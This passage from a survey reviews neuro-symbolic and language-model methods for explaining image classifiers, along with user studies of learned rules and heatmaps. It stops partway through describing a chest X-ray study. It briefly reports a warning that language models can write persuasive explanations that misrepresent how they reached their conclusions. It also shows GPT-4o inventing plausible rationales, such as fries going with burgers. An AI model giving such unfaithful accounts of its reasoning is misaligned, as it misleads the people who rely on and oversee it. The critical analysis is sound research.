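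NeSyViT, a successor to NeSyFOLD, uses this idea. It adds a sparse concept layer to a vision transformer and trains the layer so that single units respond to recognisable things. FOLD-SE-M can then learn rules from which units are on or off, as it does with filters. But the added layer changes the model, so the rules describe a transformer built to be readable rather than an existing trained one. The rules still don't specify where the concepts are in the image.

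### How the position disappears

In NeSyFOLD, the loss occurs in the second step. Suppose an activation map has a 3 in the top left corner, a 4 in the bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else. Its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and it stays 5 if the 3 and the 4 move elsewhere in the map. The tower and the house with three windows each could therefore produce the same row in the table, even if the activation maps showed the windows stacked in one case and side by side in the other.

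The rules could not use the positions anyway because, like those of Anchors, they have no variables for parts of the image. The X in `bathtub(X)` stands for the whole image. Logicians call such rules propositional because each condition is a complete statement that is true or false of the image. Padalkar and colleagues suggest writing new rules by hand from filters that already have names, such as "an image with sand and water shows a beach", but that rule would also classify an oasis as a beach.

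A propositional rule can still depend on arrangement if a single filter has learned one, as with the VGG16 filter for animals on branches.

### Relations from a knowledge graph

Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, tries to recover relations between concepts using a common-sense knowledge graph, a large network of statements such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle". The thesis first matches single filters in the last layer of ResNet-152 to named concepts. For each image, it takes the ten concepts whose filters respond most strongly and looks up every pair in the graph. It treats the statements it finds as candidates for what the CNN has learned.

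The thesis tests each candidate on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around related objects and named the relation. The program cuts out boxes that show the relation and passes them through the CNN. If the filters for both concepts are among the ten most active, the thesis counts the relation as learned.

For one photograph of a person working on a vehicle, the concepts included "motorbike", "wheel", "bicycle", "person" and "hand". Two of the graph's 30 candidates passed the test: "person has a hand" and "wheel is part of a bicycle". Across a data set of 40 human activities, the graph produced 2,495 different candidates for single images, and 9% of them passed. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, 3% passed.

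The test is too weak to support the conclusion, because a CNN that had learned nothing about how wheels and bicycles belong together could pass it. The test shows that the CNN detects a wheel and a bicycle in the same picture, but a wheel leaning against a bicycle would activate the same two filters. The program never compares the positions of the filters' responses, and the words "is part of" come from the graph.

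For the rules, the thesis instead uses the language model GPT-4 to list features typical of each class, and a method based on CLIP matches these phrases to units in the CNN. The ILP system FastLAS then learns rules from the ten most active phrases for each image. Some phrases contain a relation, such as "a person with a cigarette in their hand", but FastLAS treats the whole phrase as one condition. It can't separate the relation from the phrase or apply it to other objects, so these rules are propositional too.

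The rules also performed badly. With 4,000 training images, they found the correct class for 20.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 9.3% of the activity photographs, even though an answer counted as correct if the right class was among up to five suggestions. A simple linear classifier using the CNN's activations scored 67.5% and 71.8%, so the CNN contained far more information than the rules could use.

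Ferreira dos Santos attributes the failure mainly to the phrases. "Shaped object" was active for almost every class, and photographs of people watching television produced "fresh vegetables" and "clean dishes". FastLAS learned 65 rules for "riding a bike". Some had sensible conditions, such as a tire or a sidewalk, but the rules did not generalize to new images.

FastLAS learned the rules from the images' true classes, not the CNN's predictions, and the thesis reports their accuracy rather than their fidelity to the CNN. The rules are therefore closer to a new classifier that uses some of the CNN's activations than to the approximation of the CNN's reasoning that the thesis presents.

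### Relations from sample images

HESIP, a system from Macquarie University in Australia, gets its relations from the objects in the images (Salam, Schwitter and Orgun, 2021, *Generating and Modifying Natural Language Explanations*). After a neural network classifies the user's image, HESIP selects sample images of the predicted class, describes their objects and relations, and learns probabilistic rules. It writes the matching rule in a restricted form of English that a program can also read. A user who finds a mistake can correct the sentence, and HESIP uses the correction to learn a better rule.

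HESIP's rules are relational and explain a separate classifier, but no heatmap connects the rules to the classifier. HESIP describes the objects in the samples whether or not the classifier used them. Corrections from users can make the rules match the classifier even less because, like constraints on CoReX's rules, they don't change the classifier itself.

### Learning the symbols together with the rules

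All these methods start with named parts or finished filters. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, which instead learns its symbols and rules at the same time. γILP is itself a classifier and doesn't explain another network.

For simple scenes of coloured shapes, γILP cuts out each shape and converts it into a list of numbers with a pretrained encoder. It groups similar shapes into clusters and gives each cluster a variable. A small network then learns which combinations of clusters indicate the class. Training minimises the sum of the classification error and a measure of how loosely the clusters fit, so it can adjust the clusters and the rules together. A condition belongs to a rule if its weight in the trained network exceeds a threshold.

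The conditions have no names at first. In one rule learned for Kandinsky patterns, a picture belongs to the class if `p1(V,R)` holds, where V and R are two clusters. Gao and colleagues gave a multimodal language model sample shapes from both clusters and asked how they were related. Both clusters contained triangles, in different colours, so the model labelled the relation "same shape (triangle) with different colors". A second rule expressed the same relation for circles, and the researchers merged the two into a general rule about any shape.

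They tested three patterns, with 30 pictures for training and 30 for testing in each case. "One red" means at least one red object, and "one triangle" at least one triangle. "Two pairs" requires two separate pairs with matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. The table shows the best accuracy from ten runs:

| Pattern | γILP with a transformer as encoder | The transformer alone | ResNet | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
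|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| One red | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| One triangle | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

These are good results for so few examples, though using the best of ten runs makes every method look better. With a different encoder, γILP reached only 0.64 on the two pairs and 0.77 on the other patterns.

The rule for two pairs covers every positive picture, but it also accepts some negative ones because it leaves out the pair with the same colour. It also doesn't test how the shapes in a pair are related. γILP treats `p1(V,R)` as true whenever the picture contains a shape from cluster V and a shape from cluster R. The language model compares the shapes afterwards, using the clusters. As in Ferreira dos Santos's thesis, the program detects only that two things occur together, and something outside it supplies the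 relation.

γILP does learn genuine relations when the data include them. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits and supplied facts such as "this picture's digit comes directly after that one's", without revealing the digits. γILP found complete rules for even numbers, odd numbers, "less than" and "predecessor". It failed on two tasks that needed rules with at least four and six variables. For pictures with spatial structure, the researchers leave the task to future work.

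### Programs that ask a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can name thousands of objects without labelled examples, but it may be unreliable at working out a rule. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the positive images show birthday cakes with candles. A model proposed the rule that an image must contain a candle, but one of the negative images also contained candles.

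Their method leaves the looking to the model and the reasoning to a search program. First, the model lists objects, properties and actions that appear in the examples. For every image, it then records which of these are present. The search program combines the records with "and", "or", "not", counting and comparison, and looks for the combination that best separates positive from negative images. Among equally accurate programs, it prefers the most probable one. It gives a term e a higher probability the more typical it is of the positive images:

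P(e) ∝ (n_pos / N_pos) · n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg)

Here n_pos and n_neg are the numbers of positive and negative images that contain the term, and N_pos is the total number of positive images. Suppose there are six positive and six negative images. Candles appear in all six positive images and three negative ones, which gives 1 · 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Cakes appear in all six positive images and one negative one, which gives 1 · 6/7 ≈ 0.86. "Cake" alone would classify 11 of the 12 images correctly. If no negative image contains both, "cake and candles" is the better rule because it classifies all 12 correctly.

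Wüst and colleagues tested five models with and without the search program on five data sets. The program raised each model's average accuracy by between 5.5 and 13.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with complex rules, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 46.1% to 86.1%. However, one model fell from 77.9% to 70.1% on a data set of everyday photographs with logical rules. The method also did well against models that reason at length before they answer. On CLEVR-Hans3, GPT-5 scored 65.0% with extended reasoning, while its version without reasoning scored 68.3% with the search program and used less than a tenth as much text.

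The programs are easy to correct. In the CLEVR-Hans3 examples, some colours happen to coincide with a class, and one model's programs relied on red and gold. Deleting these two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3%. Unlike a constraint on CoReX's rules, this edit changes the classifier itself, because the program makes the decision.

The method therefore replaces a classifier instead of explaining one, and it uses no heatmap. The model's record of an image lists objects and their properties but does not represent them as separate things with positions. Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the method handles spatial relations. For example, a program can require an image to contain a cake and candles, but it cannot require the candles to be on the cake.

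One could turn the program into a surrogate for a CNN by using the CNN's predictions as labels. But the program's facts could include features that the CNN doesn't detect, as could the descriptions in Collevati and colleagues' study.

### Rules that share the decision

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of language models. A model asked for typical features of a class without being shown any images may list things that nobody could see in a picture. An earlier method produced the condition "presence of allergic response" for basophils, a kind of white blood cell, and "high-demand for housing" for satellite images of dense housing.

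Concept-RuleNet starts from the images. A vision-language model describes features in a sample of training pictures, and a language model turns these into conditions and joins up to three of them in a rule. To classify a new picture, a vision-language model estimates how likely each condition is to be true. The weakest condition determines the score of a rule, and the best rule determines the score of a class. The system then mixes this score with that of an ordinary vision-language model:

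final score = (1 − λ) · model's score + λ · rule score

In one example, the model scored "basophil" at 0.48 and another cell type at 0.52. The best rule for basophils scored 0.95, so with λ = 0.5 the final score for "basophil" was 0.715.

Accuracy on satellite images rose from 41.33% to 57.33% with one of the models, compared with 48.00% for rules that a language model wrote without seeing images. The average advantage over those rules was about five points. For blood cells, however, the best accuracy in the main comparison was 19.35%, while random guessing among the eight cell types would give about 12.5%. Accuracy that low would make the system of little use to a doctor, even with readable rules.

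The mixing also makes the role of the rule unclear, because the rule is neither a surrogate for the ordinary model nor a full replacement. If the rules and the ordinary model favour the same class, the rule may have made no difference. If they disagree and the ordinary model's score decides the class, the best rule for that class still looks like a reason, although it had little to do with the result. Showing both scores next to the rule would make this visible. The conditions are whole phrases, so the rules contain no relations between parts. There is also no heatmap to show where a condition holds.

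### Language models that describe heatmaps

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) explains the decisions of an existing classifier, VGG16, but does not learn rules. It uses concept relevance propagation to find the five filters most relevant to a decision, and GPT-4o to explain their role in words. For each filter, GPT-4o first receives the images in which the filter was most relevant and names what they have in common. It then receives the original image, the filter's heatmap and relevance, and that name, and explains how the filter supports the prediction. Finally, it summarises all five explanations without receiving the images again.

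For a photograph of a lizard, one filter was named "circular holes or openings". Its heatmap highlighted the animal's eye, so the explanation was that the eye is round and that eyes are part of lizards. This explanation is reasonable and would have taken a person some time to write.

The second example, a photograph of a cheeseburger, shows the danger. The third most relevant filter was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel", based on images of sticks and matches. The heatmap highlighted French fries. GPT-4o explained that the filter had recognised the fries, which made the network more confident because people often serve fries with cheeseburgers.

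The heatmap shows only that the filter responded to the region with the fries and that this response counted in favour of "cheeseburger". The idea that the network associates fries with burgers comes from GPT-4o's general knowledge. The network may simply respond to thin parallel shapes, in which case matches would have the same effect. Replacing the fries in the photograph with matches would help to test this, but the method doesn't include such a test.

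The instructions to GPT-4o encourage plausible stories. If the highlighted region doesn't resemble the filter's name, GPT-4o should consider whether the two often occur together. In one example, the image shows a camel on grass and the filter is named for sand, and the correct answer is supposed to be that the network recognised sand. The network may have learned to expect camels in deserts, but the filter may also have the wrong name, and GPT-4o is supposed to assume the first explanation.

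In a survey of 21 volunteers, participants agreed in 78% of cases that the name described a common pattern in the example images, but in only 61% that the description identified the highlighted area of the original image. These ratings measure how well the words fit the pictures, since the volunteers could not tell whether the explanation was true of the network.

### Rules from experts

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) presents FLUENT, a method in which experts supply both the words and the rules. For example, an entomologist might write that a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hind-leg hair. FLUENT trains a detector for each feature, using the inner activations of a pretrained network, then chooses the expert's rule that best fits the detectors'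 outputs and the classifier's label.

The pictures that accompany the rule can illustrate features the image lacks, which ordinary heatmaps can't. For a feature that should be present, FLUENT covers each patch of the image in turn and highlights the one that lowers the detector's score most when covered. For a feature that should be absent, it finds a similar image that has the feature and highlights it there. A user can then see what a fuzzy body looks like and check that the bee in question doesn't have one. However, the highlights come from the feature detectors and do not show which regions mattered to the classifier's decision.

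FLUENT allows for errors by the classifier and the detectors. For a rule r, the score is

w(r) = P(observed label | class of r) · Σ Π P(detector's answer | true state) · P(true state)

where the sum runs over all combinations of features that satisfy the rule, and the product over the features that the rule mentions. The first factor lets the classifier's label influence the choice, sometimes against the evidence in the picture.

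Take two simplified rules, "green and not fuzzy" for one kind of bee and "fuzzy and not green" for another. Suppose 30% of bees are green and 50% are fuzzy. The green detector answers "yes" for 90% of green bees and 10% of others, and the fuzzy detector answers "no" for 80% of bees that aren't fuzzy and 20% of those that are. For a certain photograph, the detectors answer "green" and "not fuzzy". The features then contribute

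- (0.9 · 0.3) · (0.8 · 0.5) = 0.108 to the first rule
- (0.1 · 0.7) · (0.2 · 0.5) = 0.007 to the second

But suppose the classifier labels the bee as the fuzzy kind, as it does for 90% of fuzzy bees and 5% of green ones. The first rule now scores 0.05 · 0.108 = 0.0054, and the second 0.9 · 0.007 = 0.0063. FLUENT would select "fuzzy and not green", although both detectors indicated the opposite. This may be the right choice if the classifier is more reliable than the detectors, but the user would get an explanation that matches the label and contradicts the picture. The confidence score would at least show the doubt, since the two rules have almost equal scores.

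Mirhaji and colleagues write that such a rule interprets the evidence in the experts' terms and is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". The rules combine features with "and", "or" and "not", and contain no relations between parts.

### Better names, and what they refer to

LLEXICORP's first step could usefully name the numbered filters in CoReX's rules in minutes. This step is also the most closely linked to the classifier, because the filter's relevance determines which images GPT-4o receives. The rules and their relations would stay the same, and the heatmaps would still show where each filter responded.

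A filter's name is a prediction that can be tested on new images. If the filter detects wooden sticks, its relevance should be high in images of pencils or chopsticks and low in images of green beans. If its relevance is equally high for all of them, "thin parallel shapes" would be a better name. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, and it would show whether a filter named "eye" also detects dark buttons.

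The risk grows when the language model explains a decision instead of just naming a filter. It has the photograph and the label, so it can write a convincing justification without any information about the network. If a CNN classified a husky as a wolf because of snow, a vision-language model could still justify the label by accurately describing the animal's pointed ears and thick fur. More capable models will describe pictures more accurately, but this doesn't bring them closer to what the CNN relied on. It may even make the problem harder to notice, because fewer explanations will contain an obvious mistake such as fresh vegetables in front of a television.

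## Studies of people given learned rules

Researchers can evaluate explanations by asking which ones people prefer, testing whether people understand them, or measuring how well people perform a task with their help. The results may differ. In the experiment on black image borders by Achtibat and colleagues, the people who saw concept heatmaps with example images performed best but gave their explanations the lowest ratings for clarity. In other cases, preference and performance agree. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of several formats for showing how a classifier decides, in which people were faster and more accurate with decision tables and also found them easiest to use. People's preference for an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that it works.

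### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner can also teach its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data. ILP systems are strong learners by design, but showing that one is ultra-strong requires an experiment with people. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no such experiment before their own.

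They modelled their measure of understanding on reading tests for schoolchildren, in which a child reads a short text and answers questions about it. In their version, a logic program replaces the text, as in this example adapted from theirs:

```
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
mother(ruth,paul).
father(paul,nina).
```

The question is whether `p(ruth,nina)` is true, and it is, because Ruth is Paul's mother and Paul is Nina's father. A careful reader will notice that `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent". A program's comprehensibility is people's average accuracy in classifying new cases after briefly studying the program.

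The first experiment tested the effect of invented helper predicates such as `p1`. The helper makes it possible to define `p` with three rules instead of four (one for each combination of father and mother), but the reader has to work out what `p1` stands for. Comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained predicates without meaningful names. Readers may therefore find CoReX's numbered concepts hard to use, even in a short rule.

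In the second experiment, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly when given a definition from Metagol, an ILP system. The experiments covered family relations and, as Rabold and colleagues note, an invented chemistry with the same structure, where knowing about families did not help. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand from an abstract definition.

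This is a good argument for giving people rules as well as examples, but participants only had to apply Metagol's definition, which was correct. A rule that imitates an image classifier should instead help people predict what the classifier will do. VGG16's rule for the Picasso faces accepts a face with one eye on the chin, so someone who had learned the rule perfectly would predict that VGG16 accepts that face too, and might be wrong.

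To apply Michie's criterion to a classifier, researchers could show two groups the same images with the classifier's answers and give only one group the learned rule. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers for new images. The rule would pass if the group that had it did better.

### When a learned rule makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, investigated whether a learned rule can also do harm. They define its effect as

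E = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the rule, and C is the average accuracy of people who learned without it. If the two groups score 70% and 60%, the effect is 0.10. If the group with the explanation scores only 50%, the effect is −0.10 and the explanation is harmful, even if everything in it is true.

The task was to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Many people already play it well, so the researchers also designed the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

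An ILP system called MIPlain learned the winning strategy. Its rules rely on pairs, where a pair is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, X should make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none. Suppose X holds the top left corner and the centre, and O holds the top middle and the bottom right corner. If X takes the middle square on the left, X has pairs in the left column and the middle row, and O can block only one.

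Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two and five in three. During training, they chose between two moves in nine positions and then learned which was right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, generated from MIPlain's rules. Both groups then faced the first 15 positions again, rotated or flipped, and explained six of their moves in writing.

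People who received learned rules did significantly better than people who learned alone when the rules were simple enough, and significantly worse when the rules were too complex.

Ai and colleagues describe the difference with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. One concerns the number of possible programs among which a learner would have to search. With m rule templates, p predicates, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, this number is

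m^n · p^((1+j)·n)

With four templates, five predicates and two conditions per rule, each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 · 5³ = 500. Two rules allow 250,000 programs, and five allow about 31 trillion. MIPlain's strategy for winning in two moves has two rules, and its strategy for three moves adds five more. Ai and colleagues expect harm when the number of possible programs exceeds what people can handle.

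The other limit is the effort of applying a rule, which they estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. Working out one legal move on a board of nine squares takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer (which contains the board before and after the move) and 1 for the result "true". A learned rule should help only if applying it takes clearly less effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs is a shortcut because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply by the opponent. For a win in one move there is nothing to shorten, so the learned rule shouldn't help.

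The first limit is hard to use for prediction because the formula gives the size of the search space but not the size at which people fail. Ai and colleagues tested this limit by looking at rules that participants could not fully recall, which researchers can identify only by running the experiment.

The limits may also be different for images. Ai and colleagues point out that explaining a move in a game involves its future consequences, whereas explaining a classification usually involves only the case at hand. But the experiment suggests that fidelity shouldn't be the only goal when choosing between rules. Popper's rules for the Adience photographs of men, for example, had the same fidelity with two filters as with 390. Nobody could remember the longer version, and trying to might leave a person worse off than just looking at the photographs.

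*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) later applied the same test to explanations from large language models. Participants had to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. One group learned alone, another received explanations generated by a program using language models, and a third received short explanations by experts. According to the study's subtitle, the generated explanations "do not yet suffice" to teach the strategy. Newer models may do better, but their explanations would need to pass the same kind of test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached their conclusions, and argues for testing whether people can use the explanations they are given.

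### Verbal explanations for aerial views of graves

In *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains*, Thaler and Schmid (2021) studied a task closer to image classification. Participants classified aerial views of ancient grave sites with the help of a machine-learning system. The task was invented, like the one in Bamberg's first experiments. Thaler and Schmid argue that explanations need words even when a decision depends on images, because words can convey which feature values and relations were critical.

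The online experiment independently varied whether its 190 participants received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors. This produced four groups, of about 48 people each if the groups were equal in size.

People given explanations better understood which factors determined a grave site's class. They and the system together also made better decisions on new cases. They were more confident in their decisions and trusted the system more.

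This is the best evidence from Bamberg that verbal explanations of relations in images help people, since it covers both understanding and performance. Neither of the two factors involved heatmaps, so it doesn't show that words are better than a heatmap or that adding a heatmap helps. An invented task has the advantage that nobody knows the answers beforehand, but a pathologist has years of experience with tissue slides and may gain less from a rule.

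Joint performance could have improved because people followed the system more often or because they got better at rejecting its wrong answers. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 70. If an explanation persuades the person to always follow the system, their joint score rises to 90, but the person no longer catches any errors. To score above 90, the person has to reject some of the system's wrong answers. More trust is therefore welcome only if people can still tell when the system is wrong.

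### Which explanations people prefer

In their near-miss study, Rabold and colleagues tested preferences by asking 73 people to judge explanations of two concepts, "grandfather" and Winston's toy-block arch. The researchers excluded another 78 participants for finishing in ten minutes or less or failing an attention check.

For the first concept, participants imagined talking to a friend called Kate, whose culture defines family relations differently. For the second, they imagined showing a new structure to their five-year-old son. There were four types of explanation:

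| Type | Grandfather | Arch |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | a male parent of one of your parents | two rectangular blocks that don't touch and support a triangular one |
| Example | Ian, the male parent of Kate's parent Tom | drawing of an arch |
| Near miss | Jodie, Tom's female parent, is a grandmother | drawing of an arch with touching pillars |
| Far miss | Mat, Tom's male child, is Ian's grandson | drawing with touching pillars and a rectangular roof |

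When participants chose between single explanations, 51 of the 73 preferred the rule to the example for "grandfather", while 58 preferred the example to the rule for the arch. They then compared explanations two at a time. The four types form six pairs, and the six pairs allow 15 comparisons. The table shows each pair's share of all the choices:

| Pair | Grandfather | Arch |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and example | 0.32 | 0.25 |
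| Example and near miss | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Rule and near miss | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Example and far miss | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Rule and far miss | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Near miss and far miss | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Each pair appears in five of the 15 comparisons, so it can receive at most one third of all choices. For "grandfather", the rule with an example came close to this maximum, winning about 96% of its comparisons. For the arch, the example with a near miss won about 81% and the rule with an example about 75%. The gap between these two is small, between 11 and 33 of the 1,095 choices, allowing for rounding.

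For the arch, the example received 45% of the choices among single explanations, the rule 30%, the near miss 18% and the far miss 8%. If people had added up the appeal of the two parts in each combination, the rule with an example would have ranked above the near miss with an example. The near miss seems to appeal more next to an example, which gives people something to compare it with.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was for three purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5:

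| Concept and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: why an example belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather: what doesn't belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch: why an example belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
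| Arch: what doesn't belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Near misses scored highest for showing what falls outside a concept. Their lead over far misses was statistically significant for "grandfather" but not for the arch. Rabold and colleagues suggest that the arches may have been too simple for the difference to matter. The far miss for the arch also had the same fault as the near miss, touching pillars, as well as a different roof.

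Rabold and colleagues infer from these ratings that near misses can help people avoid false positives, cases wrongly accepted as members of a class. This is plausible, but participants never classified anything. They presumably knew what a grandfather was and were judging what would help somebody else, so the ratings reflect their ideas about teaching. Muggleton and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test understanding, using systems that react to their surroundings. People understood a system less well when they learned why it had not done something than when they learned why it had, though they still performed adequately.

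Rabold later took the preferences as a sign that combining verbal and visual explanations helps people understand machine-learning systems. The arch results partly support this, since the rule with a drawing of an arch was a close second. But the most preferred option was a pair of drawings, and for "grandfather" all the explanations were in words. The drawings were plain pictures of blocks, not heatmaps, and no neural network was involved.

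### Bird experts and CoReX

Finzel and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations from CoReX itself. They chose birds because experts were easier to find than for medical images, and because similar species often differ in details of their appearance. The photographs came from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird pictures. The researchers trained networks to separate two groups of species within each of two bird families:

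| Family | One class | Other class | F1 on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | Brewer's and vesper sparrows | fox and song sparrows | 0.920 and 0.950 |
| Blackbirds | Brewer's and rusty blackbirds | red-winged and tricolored blackbirds | 0.966 and 0.960 |

The two F1 values refer to the two choices of target class. Two experts from a Bavarian bird conservation association and a biologist trained in identifying birds helped prepare the material, which the researchers translated into German.

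Four other people then ranked the explanations. Finzel and colleagues first mention three experts, trained in identifying or counting birds, and then add a professional bird photographer, which makes four raters. After a short training session, each rater independently ranked four types of explanation by usefulness, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst:

- heatmaps of the relevant concepts
- a rule translated into words
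- the heatmaps together with the verbal rule
- an official description of the species

The study had 64 items, half for sparrows and half for blackbirds. Finzel and colleagues use "item" to mean an explanation to be rated, so the study may have covered only 16 birds, with four explanations each.

The combined explanations and the official descriptions both ranked above the heatmaps alone and the text alone. Finzel and colleagues conclude that the experts clearly preferred combined explanations.

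To check whether the raters agreed with one another, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement among the raters and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random rankings give about 0.

| Items | Alpha | Disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 0.70 | 30% |
| Blackbirds | 0.18 | 82% |
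| All | 0.44 | 56% |

On the scale Finzel and colleagues use, values from 0.67 to 0.79 indicate moderate agreement and values between 0 and 0.67 indicate low agreement. Agreement was moderate for sparrows but low overall. For blackbirds, the raters disagreed almost as much as if they had ranked the explanations at random, so an average ranking is a poor guide to what any one of them found useful. With only four raters, one person with unusual preferences can also change the result considerably, even if the same four people are shown more birds.

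The comparison also favoured the combined explanation, which contained everything in the heatmaps and the text. A rater who found both even slightly useful had a reason to rank it above either one, even if the rule and the heatmaps were unrelated. A fairer comparison would include heatmaps with a rule from a different bird, or with a false relation such as "left of" in place of "right of". If raters ranked these just as highly, they would be rewarding the amount of information rather than the match between the picture and the rule.

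The high ranking of the official descriptions suggests that the raters were judging how well an explanation helps to identify a bird. The official descriptions are correct and written for that purpose, but they contain no information about the network. If the network had recognised sparrows by the branches they sat on, these descriptions would have been just as useful to a birder, and a faithful explanation would have looked unhelpful.

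The study supports only the claim that, for sparrows at least, a few bird experts found a heatmap and a rule more useful together than separately. This is useful to know because the second format could have distracted them. The study had no task with right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the raters understood the networks or could spot their mistakes. To test this, researchers could use the same photographs and have experts study one type of explanation, then predict which class the network would choose for new birds, including some it gets wrong.

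## Experiments that show people heatmaps and text together

The bird experts who judged CoReX's explanations ranked a heatmap with a rule above either one alone, but they did not use the explanations to make decisions. In several larger experiments outside the ILP literature, people saw a heatmap, a text or both, then judged a case or predicted what the classifier would do, and researchers counted how often they were right. The text was prose from a language model, sentences from a template or a list of features. None of it was a rule learned by ILP, so the results apply to learned rules only by analogy.

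### Why pictures and words might work together

The case for combining heatmaps and text comes from the psychology of learning. In *For Whom Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (1994), Richard Mayer and Valerie Sims showed students an animation of a bicycle pump or of the human lungs. Students who heard the narration during the animation later found more solutions to new problems than those who heard it before or after. Mayer and Sims reasoned that a learner builds one mental model from the words and another from the pictures, and can connect the two only while both are in mind. The advantage was strong only for students with good spatial ability.

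According to cognitive load theory, a related idea, working memory is limited but can take in more when information comes in more than one form. If so, a heatmap that marks a spout and a handle should make a sentence about how they are arranged easier to understand.

However, an explanation of a classifier may accompany a wrong answer, and people who absorb it may then do worse. Students who absorb a lesson about a pump do well because the lesson is true.

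### Heatmaps on their own

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured what heatmaps achieve without text. They asked 320 people with no special training whether a network's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

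| Help besides the confidence score | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from hiding parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These scores are low partly because Nguyen and colleagues chose difficult pictures. The network had mislabelled two thirds of them, half of these because of deliberate tampering, so someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%. When the researchers left out the tampered pictures and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, heatmaps raised accuracy on everyday objects from 84.8% with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.8%. On dog breeds, people did worse than the network alone, with or without a heatmap.

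As a control, one heatmap was made without the classifier, by a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture. This heatmap also helped with everyday objects, so part of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the main object, which requires no information about the classifier.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that access to heatmaps changed neither accuracy nor confidence when people tried to identify hotels from photographs of rooms. The 54 participants used a search tool that helps investigators of human trafficking. But the heatmaps were optional, and the researchers excluded seven people who had access and never opened one, which left only 19 people in the heatmap group.

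Wazzan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind CoReX. The heatmaps helped people identify features that mattered to a network, but were less helpful for predicting its answers for new images. Rules are supposed to help people make those predictions.

### Chest X-rays with a heatmap, a text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on combined explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI system. For each image, the AI named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

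Every participant worked through four sets of 20 X-rays, in random order:

- advice with no explanation
- advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- advice with a written explanation
- advice with both

Participants believed each set came from a different AI model, but the same classifier produced all the advice. A separate network wrote the text from the predicted finding and the classifier's internal activations. It had learned from sentences in real radiology reports, so its explanations included the locations, sizes and expressions of doubt that radiologists use.

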